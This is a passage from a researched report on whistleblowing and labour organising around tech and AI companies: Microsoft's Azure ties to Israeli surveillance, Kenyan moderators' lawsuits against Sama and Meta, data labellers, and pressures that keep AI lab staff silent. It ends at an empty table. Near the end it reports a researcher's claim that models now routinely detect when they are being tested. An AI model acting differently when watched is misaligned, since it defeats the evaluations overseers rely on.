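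The reporting needed both the documents and the interviews. The documents recorded that the unit planned to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure and that Microsoft expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. They apparently did not state the project's purpose, which the intelligence sources explained. One said the unit was not supposed to tell Microsoft's Israeli executives exactly what the files were, but did tell them that it had run out of space for audio, adding, "It's pretty clear what it is."

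Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had never been aware of anyone using its services to surveil civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's announcement in September.

### From the first protests to the September decision

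No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by current and former Microsoft workers, protested outside the company's developer conference in May 2024. It wants Microsoft to cut its ties to Israel and pay reparations to Palestinians. In October 2024, Microsoft fired two employees who had organised a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza.

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could then cross-check with its own AI systems for selecting targets. In April an employee interrupted a speech at Microsoft's 50th anniversary celebration. Microsoft dismissed that employee and another protester.

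Microsoft published the result of its first review on 15 May, saying it had acted on concerns from employees and the public about media reports (Microsoft, 2025). It said that an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud and AI technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It did not publish the review itself. The AP, in a report carried by Fortune, noted that the statement appeared to be Microsoft's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war. On 19 May, an engineer interrupted Nadella's keynote at that year's developer conference.

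On 15 August, nine days after the joint investigation appeared, Microsoft announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would conduct a second review, because the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He also announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

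### Why Microsoft could not see the recordings

A cloud provider knows who its customers are, which services they use, where their data is stored and how much they pay, all without opening their files. Microsoft promises customers that it will not look at their content in this kind of investigation, and Smith said it did not do so here. Covington's team worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents, emails and messages. These could show that the ministry was storing a great deal of data in the Netherlands, but not that the data consisted of intercepted calls.

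The people who knew this worked in Israeli intelligence. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which he said drew partly on outsiders with information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy promises to customers. Those promises are reasonable, since few hospitals or newspapers would use a cloud company that searched their files whenever someone accused them of something. But they make Microsoft's ban on using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians depend heavily on customers telling the truth or on someone else exposing those who lie.

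Customer privacy does not fully explain the failure of the first review, though. Covington didn't open the ministry's files either, but it found supporting evidence in records that Microsoft had held all along. The earlier reviewers may not have known which unit or data centre to ask about, or their question may have been too narrow. A search for evidence that technology harmed people in Gaza could miss evidence that a customer stored surveillance data in Europe. Some employees in Israel may also have known more than they told the company. Without the full reviews, outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right.

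No such review could cover every use. Microsoft acknowledged in May that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on cloud services from other providers.

### The dismissals of August 2025

Protesters set up encampments at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle, that August. On 26 August seven people occupied Smith's office until police arrested them. FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest* reports 25 arrests in eight days.

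Two of the seven, Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli, still worked for Microsoft. The company dismissed them by voicemail, citing serious breaches of its policies during "the break-in at the executive offices" (CTech's *Microsoft fires two employees after Gaza protest at president’s office*). A day later it dismissed Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan, who had taken part in the encampments (The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*). JNS's *Microsoft fires four employees after anti-Israel protesters break into president's office* wrongly places all four in the office, but reports that Microsoft dismissed the second pair for joining demonstrations that "created significant safety concerns for our employees". Smith said Microsoft respected freedom of expression as long as people exercised it lawfully.

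Hattle replied that the protesters were there because Microsoft was supplying Israel with the tools for genocide and "gaslighting and misdirecting its own workers" about it. Israel denies the accusation of genocide. Her complaint about misdirection looks stronger since the September announcement, because Microsoft had to revise the official finding that staff had been left with all summer. But Microsoft said it objected to how the four had protested, and the later finding does not bear on that.

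US labour law would probably have given Hattle and Fameli little help. The Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Fansteel* in 1939 that an employer may dismiss workers who seize its premises, even when the employer has broken labour law. Jaradat and Shan had not occupied an office, but they would still have had to connect a customer's use of Azure to their own working conditions. The Google workers who protested over Project Nimbus faced the same difficulty.

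None of the four lost their job for passing on documents. The sources of the leak remained anonymous, which was their main protection because the trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to newspapers. The Israeli intelligence sources risked prosecution under their country's secrecy laws.

### What caused the decision

The order of events is the best evidence of what led Microsoft to act. Workers had protested publicly for well over a year without getting any service cut off. Their complaints and the AP's report led to a review, which cleared the company. Microsoft opened another review, by Covington, within nine days of the joint investigation's publication and disabled services within seven weeks. The Redmond encampments and the office sit-in came after Microsoft had announced the Covington review, so they cannot have prompted it, although they may have made managers keener to finish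 it.

The services Microsoft cut off also match the press investigation better than the protesters' demands. It disabled storage and AI services used by one unit, while the campaign wanted a complete break. Smith credited the Guardian and did not mention the protests. That omission is weak evidence that the protests had little effect, since a company that has just fired protesters has good reason not to suggest that protest works. But the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker group that opposes such contracts, also writes that the revelations "sparked" the decision, amid pressure from staff, shareholders and human rights groups (AFSC's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*).

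The August investigation was more precise than the AP's, which was also widely reported, so publicity alone does not seem to have been enough. The August report named a unit, a type of file and a data centre, which gave Microsoft's lawyers specific claims to check and made another general denial risky. Much of this detail came from the leaked documents, and the Israeli sources explained what the files were used for.

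The evidence that investors influenced Microsoft is the weakest. In July 2025, 60 investors asked the company to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. Together they held $80 million in shares, less than 0.003 percent of Microsoft's value of more than $3 trillion. +972 Magazine presents Microsoft's first review as a response to pressure that included this request, but Microsoft had published the result of that review two months before the request. The investors may have had more influence on the oversight changes Microsoft announced in 2026, which are closer to what they asked for.

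Two other influences are harder to rule out. Someone leaked Microsoft's internal documents, and nobody outside knows whether the campaign persuaded that person to do so. If it did, the campaign had a large effect that is not apparent from the dates. Microsoft may also have feared lawsuits in Europe. Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law.

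Executives' emails and Covington's full report could show how Microsoft weighed these pressures. Microsoft describes both investigations as "attorney-directed", which would help it argue that attorney-client privilege protects them. Meta made the same argument about its research on teenagers. The public evidence suggests that Microsoft probably would not have made its decision without the precise allegations, and that the staff campaign made them harder to ignore.

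### What stayed in place, and what followed in 2026

Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation, and Smith said the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel. Ynetnews reports that the unit had hurriedly moved its data out of the Dutch data centre after the August story, possibly to Amazon. The decision therefore ended Microsoft's part in storing the recordings but may not have ended the surveillance. In Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025), published two weeks after the decision, rights groups pressed the company to go further.

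The head of Microsoft's Israeli business left in May 2026. The EFF, an American digital rights group, treated the departure as a result of the investigation, but complained that outsiders had to infer the connection. It had just joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings, and noted that the company had still not said exactly which services it had suspended.

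Microsoft declared the inquiry finished in June. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September and that Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the rules. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* notes that nobody had examined the contents of the data and that the summary does not mention the departures at Microsoft Israel.

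In the summary, Microsoft promises stricter human rights checks before national security contracts, new checks when circumstances change, and clearer guidance for staff. It will also review how it oversees employees who hold security clearances in some foreign countries. It does not explain why, but an employee whose clearance forbids them to discuss a customer's project may be unable to warn Microsoft about it. Employees can now use an internal portal to report concerns about how customers use Microsoft's technology, anonymously if they wish. The engineers who dealt with Unit 8200 could have used such a portal to raise concerns, though the reports stay inside the company.

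In July, a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to use their power as the people who build Microsoft's technology (the Israeli news site ynet, 2026). A year after the encampments, organisers were still calling on Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

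Another leak from inside Microsoft has since gone to a regulator. On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate the company over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, get medical care or visit family. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the complaint relies on a whistleblower's internal records, which Amnesty's Security Lab reviewed. Citing technical logs, the groups say Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands handle the app's monitoring, security and authentication. The Dutch authority can legally require Microsoft to hand over the information it needs to check the claim, a power that the journalists who broke the story of the phone recordings did not have.

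## Data workers and content moderators: organising in the supply chain

Some of the people who know most about an AI system have never worked for the company that sells it, just as the people who knew what Unit 8200 kept on Azure did not work for Microsoft. Data workers label images and text, rate chatbots' answers and moderate social media posts, often for contractors in low-wage countries. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) cites an estimate of 100,000 content moderators worldwide.

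### From the AI company to the worker's screen

The AI company decides what it needs, such as a filter that recognises violent text, and writes instructions for labelling examples. It sends the instructions and the unlabelled data to a contractor, which hires the workers, sets their shifts and pays them. The workers label one item at a time, often in the AI company's software. A model trained on enough of these labelled examples can predict the label for an item that nobody has checked.

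Labellers see raw training data, moderators see what users post and how long moderators get to judge each post, and raters see the guidelines that define a good answer. In December 2024 TechCrunch described new guidelines for people who rated Google's Gemini through GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. Raters could previously skip questions that needed expertise they lacked. The new guidelines told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest, so someone with no medical training might assess an answer about a rare disease. Google replied that raters also judged style and format, and that their ratings did not directly affect its algorithms.

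Workers sometimes do tasks that customers believe software is doing. In 2024 The Information reported that staff in India had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales made with Amazon's "Just Walk Out" technology, which was supposed to let shoppers leave without stopping at a till. Amazon disputed the figure and said the staff mainly labelled video to improve the system.

Data workers see only part of the process. Contractors often hide the client's name behind a project code, and a labeller rarely finds out which model used the labels. Data workers can reliably describe what they saw, their instructions and their pay, but they can say little about what the model learned.

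### Daniel Motaung, Sama and OpenAI

Sama, a San Francisco company with its largest office in Nairobi, began labelling data for Facebook in 2017. By 2019 it was also moderating posts from across Africa, according to the Kenyan news site Tech-ish. Daniel Motaung moved from South Africa that year to work for Sama as a moderator, and has said the first video he remembers showed a beheading. He led more than 100 colleagues in demanding better pay and conditions. Sama dismissed him, accusing him of bullying and of putting its relationship with Facebook at risk.

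Motaung broke his non-disclosure agreement to talk to TIME, which published his account and those of other workers in February 2022. According to the research digest MediaWell, they described widespread trauma, pay as low as $1.50 an hour and union-busting. Motaung sued Sama and Meta that May. Nothias reports in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that the companies' lawyers asked for a gag order a month later, arguing that his interviews could prejudice the case.

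In January 2023 TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* reported that Sama had also worked for OpenAI, which was building a filter to detect toxic text and needed labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train it. The people who read and labelled these passages took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said that this also covered its other costs and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. Workers told TIME they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70.

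OpenAI confirmed that Sama's staff had helped build the filter, but said that Sama was responsible for their pay and mental health care. TIME had seen payslips and contracts, so its pay figures are well supported. The workload is harder to establish because the workers and the company gave different accounts of it.

On 1 May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Workers from different contractors could now compare pay and conditions, although the vote did not require any employer to bargain with them.

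### Can Kenyans sue Meta at home?

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it is incorporated in the United States and Ireland and did not employ the moderators. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case, holding that it would be premature (JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023)).

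By then Sama was closing its moderation business. More than 180 moderators sued in March, alleging that they had lost their jobs for organising a union and that a new contractor, Majorel, had then blacklisted them. A judge held that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts in Facebook's software, and ordered it to provide medical and psychological care. Meta agreed to mediation, which failed that October, according to *Mediation fails between Meta and Kenyan moderators, rights group says* (Obulutsa, Ross and Potter, 2023). The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

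The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases in September 2024. The litigation decided only that the cases could go ahead in Kenya. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to settle a similar claim by moderators who worked for contractors.

In April 2026 the Kenyan labour court summoned a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, for cross-examination. The moderators dispute her sworn statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features (Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026)). Outsiders could learn more about how Meta supervised the work from her answers than from any of the earlier rulings.

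Four cases involving Meta were open in Kenya in 2026:

| Who is suing | Main allegations | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Motaung, since 2022 | Human trafficking, union-busting, poor mental health care | Joined with the moderators' case; cleared for a full hearing in April 2026 |
| More than 180 moderators, since 2023 | Unfair dismissal, blacklisting, psychological harm | Joined with Motaung's case; cleared for a full hearing in April 2026 |
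| Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, since 2022 | Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the Tigray war | Jurisdiction confirmed in April 2025; due back in court on 12 November 2026 |
| 30 former Sama workers, reported in August 2026 | Exploitation, and confidentiality agreements that should be void | Early stage |

The Ethiopian case shows how moderators' working conditions can affect the public. One claimant is the son of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor. Gunmen killed Meareg in November 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him (Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). The claimants want Facebook to employ enough moderators who know the local languages. The papers Frances Haugen copied include material on Ethiopia, which gives the claimants some evidence of what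 the company knew.

The moderators may not be paid even if they win in court. In November 2026 Sama told creditors that it was liquidating its assets and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). If Sama cannot pay, a judgment will be worth little unless the court also holds Meta liable.

The moderators also face opposition from politicians who want to attract outsourcing jobs. According to a petition by 35 technology workers, Kenya's president announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. The workers asked a court to stop the bill, arguing that the Senate had passed it without consulting the public (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre).

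### The medical evidence

Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, examined more than 140 of the former moderators and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety or depression. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) describes his reports to the court, in which he found severe or extremely severe PTSD in 81 percent of those he examined, with symptoms lasting at least a year after they left the job. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication. Four had developed a fear of clusters of small holes after seeing them in decomposing bodies.

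Kanyanya concluded that moderation was the main cause. The 81 percent cannot be applied to moderators in general, because the people he examined were suing over their health, and those with the worst symptoms may have been more likely to join the lawsuit. Some had lived through wars or other traumas before they took the job. But a clinician diagnosed them individually, which is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire, and daily exposure to videos of murder and child abuse is a plausible cause. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say that professionals looked after moderators' mental health at work.

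The reports also describe the conditions under which Facebook decided what to remove. Moderators initially had 70 seconds to review an item, find any violation and label it, and the limit later fell to 50 seconds. These limits are relevant to anyone studying mistakes in Facebook's moderation.

### What the glasses recorded

In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published interviews with workers at Sama who labelled video from Meta's camera-equipped Ray-Ban glasses. The reporters spoke to more than 30 employees, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses*. Data labelling was supposed to be less harmful than moderation, and the official task was to label objects such as plants and vehicles, but workers had also seen people having sex, undressing and using the toilet, as well as credit card details.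 One worker said of the people wearing the glasses, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording."

Meta said that it sometimes used contractors to review what people shared with its AI, as its privacy policy stated. It said it filtered the footage first, for example by blurring faces, but workers said the blurring sometimes failed. The British data protection regulator asked Meta for information, Kenya's regulator announced an investigation, and American customers sued over advertising that called the glasses "designed for privacy" (The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*).

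On 5 March a Sama manager told staff to refer all journalists' questions to the company without answering them. Meta ended its contract with Sama within two months of the articles, and on 16 April Sama gave 1,108 workers six days' notice of redundancy. Meta said Sama "don't meet our standards", but Sama said Meta had never told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement called the decision retaliation and said the standards were "standards of secrecy".

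Meta has not addressed the accusation of retaliation, which it could do by naming the standard and showing when it first complained to Sama. If the standard was confidentiality, Meta and its accusers could be describing the same decision. The workers who spoke to the newspapers were a small share of those who lost their jobs. By ending a supplier's contract, a client can put far more people out of work than an employer does by dismissing one whistleblower, and it doesn't have to dismiss anyone itself.

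A similar accusation is before a Spanish court. Telus, which moderated content for Meta in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end of its Meta contract. More than half of them had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. A minority union, FIST, is suing both companies and calls the layoffs retaliation, although the main unions had agreed to the redundancy package (The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026)).

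### Confidentiality, therapists and lawyers

The 30 former Sama workers who sued in 2026 want the court to declare their non-disclosure agreements void. One of them, code-named MAE, says that when he protested that all the content on his screen was sexual, the company responded by giving him an agreement to sign. The agreement had no end date, and a separate exit form required departing workers to stay silent for five years (Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

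Odongo reports that many moderators did not get suitable mental health care because they believed the agreements barred them from telling a therapist what had caused their symptoms. A therapist treating trauma needs to know what the patient saw. Therapists have their own duty of confidentiality, and a court would be unlikely to punish a patient for talking to one, but a frightened worker without a lawyer may not know that. Sama's on-site counselling avoided the secrecy problem, but patients may say less to a counsellor their employer pays. Many moderators also kept their work from their families, who could not understand why they had changed.

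Legal advice is difficult to get for the same reason. To find out whether an agreement is enforceable, a worker has to show it to a lawyer and describe the work, which the agreement may appear to forbid. One plain sentence in the agreement saying that workers may talk to doctors, therapists, lawyers and regulators could prevent much of this harm. The former Sama workers' court papers include internal emails, a training manual and links to the content, and the workers have used code names to protect themselves.

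### Why whistleblower laws miss them

Whistleblower laws usually protect an employee from their own employer, but a data worker in Nairobi works for a contractor and may know something damaging about the contractor's client in California. American law closes part of this gap. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the investor-protection law that Haugen's lawyers relied on, also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. But in *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to apply the same protection to an Argentine who worked for the company's subsidiaries in Latin America. To benefit from *Lawson*, a labeller in Kenya would probably first have to persuade a court that *Carnero* should not bar the claim.

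On a natural reading, the trade-secret immunity covers reports to American officials but not foreign ones, so it would not clearly protect a report to Kenya's data protection regulator. It also does not stop a Kenyan employer from suing for breach of a Kenyan contract. The National Labor Relations Act does not protect people working outside the United States. Kenya's Bribery Act of 2016 protects people who report bribery, so it is of little use to someone reporting intimate videos.

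The European Union's whistleblower directive expressly includes people who work for contractors and suppliers, and it covers breaches of data protection law. But a European court would struggle to make a Nairobi contractor rehire a worker. Some of the new AI bills also mention contractors, but a worker overseas would still need a court willing and able to enforce them.

### Workers as paid researchers

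Workers without legal protection can still investigate their own workplaces. The sociologist Milagros Miceli launched the Data Workers' Inquiry in July 2024 with colleagues at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and the DAIR Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. They adapted the idea from a questionnaire Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880.

The project paid 15 data workers in several countries, including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany, to research their own workplaces. Each chose a question, gathered evidence from colleagues and decided how to present it, with support from academics. In most academic studies of data work, researchers choose the questions, interview the workers and publish under their own names. The workers in this project produced essays, podcasts, films and comics. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, an Ethiopian journalist who had moderated content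 at Sama, wrote about her colleagues' trauma and drug use. In a later contribution, Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan, described being paid to chat with lonely people under invented identities. He came to suspect that he was training an AI companion or standing in for one.

Workers may tell a colleague things they would not tell a visiting professor, and an insider knows which questions to ask. Because participants are paid, they do not have to give up wages to take part. But 15 people cannot show how common a problem is, and those who volunteer may have stronger grievances than most. Readers often cannot check an anonymous interview, and the employer's side may be missing. Asia, for example, could describe his conversations in detail but could only suspect what the company did with them. The inquiry is most useful for discovering practices that nobody had thought to ask about, which regulators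 or researchers with access to company records can then measure.

### From Nairobi to a global alliance

American raters have better legal protection than Kenyan ones but face many of the same problems. In September 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, after disputes over pay and conditions. Some had organised through the Alphabet Workers Union. By comparing wages, raters had learned that GlobalLogic paid its direct hires $28 to $32 an hour, while subcontractors paid $18 to $22 for the same work. Two raters complained to the NLRB that they had lost their jobs for speaking up. Internal documents also suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train an automatic rating system, another possible reason for the layoffs. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working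 conditions.

The NLRB had rejected a similar defence in January 2024, when it ruled that Google jointly employed a group of YouTube Music contractors and had to bargain with their union. Google refused to bargain and challenged the ruling. Weeks later, while one of the contractors was addressing Austin's city council, they learned that they had been laid off. Google said their contract had expired.

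Many Kenyan labellers find work through online platforms and may not have a manager to complain to. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped offering work in Kenya. The Data Labelers Association, which Kenyan workers launched publicly in early 2025, campaigns for proper contracts, fair pay and mental health support.

In April 2025, moderators' unions from countries including Kenya, Ghana, Turkey and the Philippines formed a global alliance in Nairobi, backed by UNI Global Union, an international federation. A union in one country has little leverage on its own because a company can move the contract to another, as Meta did when it moved African moderation away from Sama. The alliance wants technology companies to accept the same rules throughout their supply chains, including limits on exposure to traumatic material, realistic quotas and the right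 to organise. If technology companies wrote these rules into their contracts, contractors could no longer win work by offering worse conditions, and the companies would find it harder to claim that they had no say over those conditions.

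## Why most technology workers stay silent, and the channels meant to help

Most researchers at the leading AI companies never criticise their employer in public, even though they earn far more than the labellers in Nairobi and many could afford a lawyer. Weak legal protection is one reason. Money, immigration rules, loyalty to colleagues and belief in the company's mission also keep people quiet, and would still do so if legal protection improved.

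### What speaking up can cost

Much of a researcher's pay comes as equity that vests over several years. Employees normally forfeit the unvested part when they leave, so a company needs no special contract to withhold it. OpenAI's old exit agreements went further and threatened equity that staff had already earned. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI employees work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them. Employees are probably most tempted to delay speaking out when their company is about to go public, as both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to do in September 2026.

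Foreign staff who lose their jobs may also have to leave the country. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common American permit for skilled workers, then generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. It is hard to know how many AI researchers keep quiet for this reason.

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a reputation for leaking could close off most of the jobs a specialist wants. Some companies forbid blacklisting in their whistleblower policies, but such a policy binds only the company that wrote it, so a rival can still quietly decline to interview a whistleblower. Retaliation can also take forms that are harder to prove than a dismissal. One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* expected an official report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

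Employees who look into their options also have to wonder whether their employer can see them doing it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) asks people to take its staff survey on a personal device and a private network, and provides a code to scan for anyone who has opened the page at work. Moving a conversation to a private app is also risky. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) lists "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct, and the company reportedly inspected the phones of the researchers it dismissed that autumn.

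Loyalty may also keep workers silent, though its effect is harder to measure. Many safety researchers took their jobs because they thought AI was dangerous, and they may believe that if they left, someone less careful would replace them. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and informed debate. That is sensible for most disputes, but an employee who likes and respects those colleagues will usually answer yes. Companies also describe contact with outsiders as a matter of trust. Koch and two other advocates quote Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, as saying he was told that OpenAI "no longer trusts me".

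### What surveys and interviews can establish

There is little good evidence on whether AI company staff know about their reporting channels or trust them. In the interviews behind AIWI's call for companies to publish their policies, many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. The interviews can't show how common this problem is, because an organisation that supports whistleblowers is likely to hear from people who are already worried.

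Researchers at the University of Manchester interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily named risks in their systems and the safeguards they wanted, but described workplaces where, as lead researcher Alessia Vlasceanu put it, raising concerns "costs you professionally". The university's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) does not report how many engineers were interviewed, and the sample extends well beyond the companies that train the most capable models. The team plans a larger survey.

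AIWI's own survey, developed with Coventry University, is closer to what is needed. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through selected routes and asks about details that probably only staff at these companies would know.

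The results will need careful reading because people with a grievance have more reason to take part, while the most frightened may not dare to, which biases the results in opposite directions. If many people leave out their employer, nobody will be able to tell whether the problem is concentrated in one company. Cautious employees may also notice that the survey page promises "no metadata collection" but elsewhere describes checking metadata on how people complete the form.

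Companies could get much better figures by surveying all their staff anonymously and publishing the response rate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index sets a benchmark that at least 70 percent of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. This could mean that staff there are content, or that nobody has felt able to speak.

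### Jacob Coxon speaks without documents

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X and said he was leaving the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, during three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.

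Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have started to vest. He therefore gave up all of it, though he kept his equity in OpenAI, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. He was also free to criticise the company, which had publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in 2024.

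The posts had more than 115 million views within about a day, though fewer people than that will have read them, since one person can account for several views. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development, and neither company immediately answered a request for comment, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In October Coxon told a New York City Council hearing that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes" (Digital Journal's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026)).

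Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

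Despite this attention, outsiders learned very little that they could check. Coxon did not identify any test that was skipped or any colleague who was overruled. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, but outside evaluators were already studying this. Meta, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it had hired Apollo Research to look for this behaviour. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan was more useful than the original posts because it came from the person responsible for the work, and because journalists and legislators can keep asking whether it is still true.

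Coxon's warning may still be right. If he was worried about where the race was heading, there may have been no incriminating document to take. But a regulator cannot investigate a general fear, and his experience suggests that an insider can reach an enormous audience without giving it any new evidence about an AI system.

### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to stop employees from taking documents. An idea that took months of experiments to find may fit on a page, and a rival that reads it can skip the experiments. Governments want these secrets too. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. When a company notices an employee copying hundreds of files, it can't tell at first whether that person is a spy or a whistleblower.

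On the page introducing its policy, OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It cites US national security as a reason to forbid current and former employees from revealing those secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. According to Transformer, executives fear their companies would become unmanageable if any employee could release secrets and call it whistleblowing.

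Users also have an interest in secrecy. An employee trying to prove that a chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm might want to copy the real conversation, which the user never agreed to share.

Teams also need to speak frankly. Engineers find faults by writing down half-formed worries and blunt criticism, and they may stop doing so if they expect their messages to be leaked to the press. Meta and Google both restricted internal discussion after leaks. But management chose those restrictions, so they are only partial evidence that leaks themselves make staff less candid.

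Companies sometimes stretch these arguments too far. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on the grounds that the laws could expose trade secrets. But many useful disclosures contain nothing a competitor could copy. An employee can report that the company released a model before finishing a promised test, or that an executive overruled the safety team, without describing how the model works. The disclosures of OpenAI's exit agreements and Meta's chatbot rules embarrassed the companies without revealing how to build their models.

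A whistleblower can often protect users' privacy by reproducing a fault with invented prompts, or by reporting how many conversations it affected, instead of disclosing the conversations themselves. It is harder to protect employees' willingness to speak frankly at work. Removing junior employees' names helps, as does disclosing only the final decision, which usually matters more than the debate before it. But sometimes the debate is the only evidence that managers knew about a danger.

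Reporting is hardest when the design itself is the danger, as with a model whose reasoning people can no longer read. Explaining that risk properly requires some technical detail, so the report would have to go to a secure government office or to an evaluator bound by confidentiality. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a non-disclosure agreement already covers evaluators' pre-release findings. The security argument for stopping staff from talking to such evaluators is therefore much weaker than the argument for stopping them from talking to the press.

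### What the companies promise their staff

The Future of Life Institute compared whistleblower policies against 29 criteria, using evidence up to June 2026, and scored each criterion from 0 to 10. The table shows the five companies with the highest average scores.

| Company | What the public can read | Average | A notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
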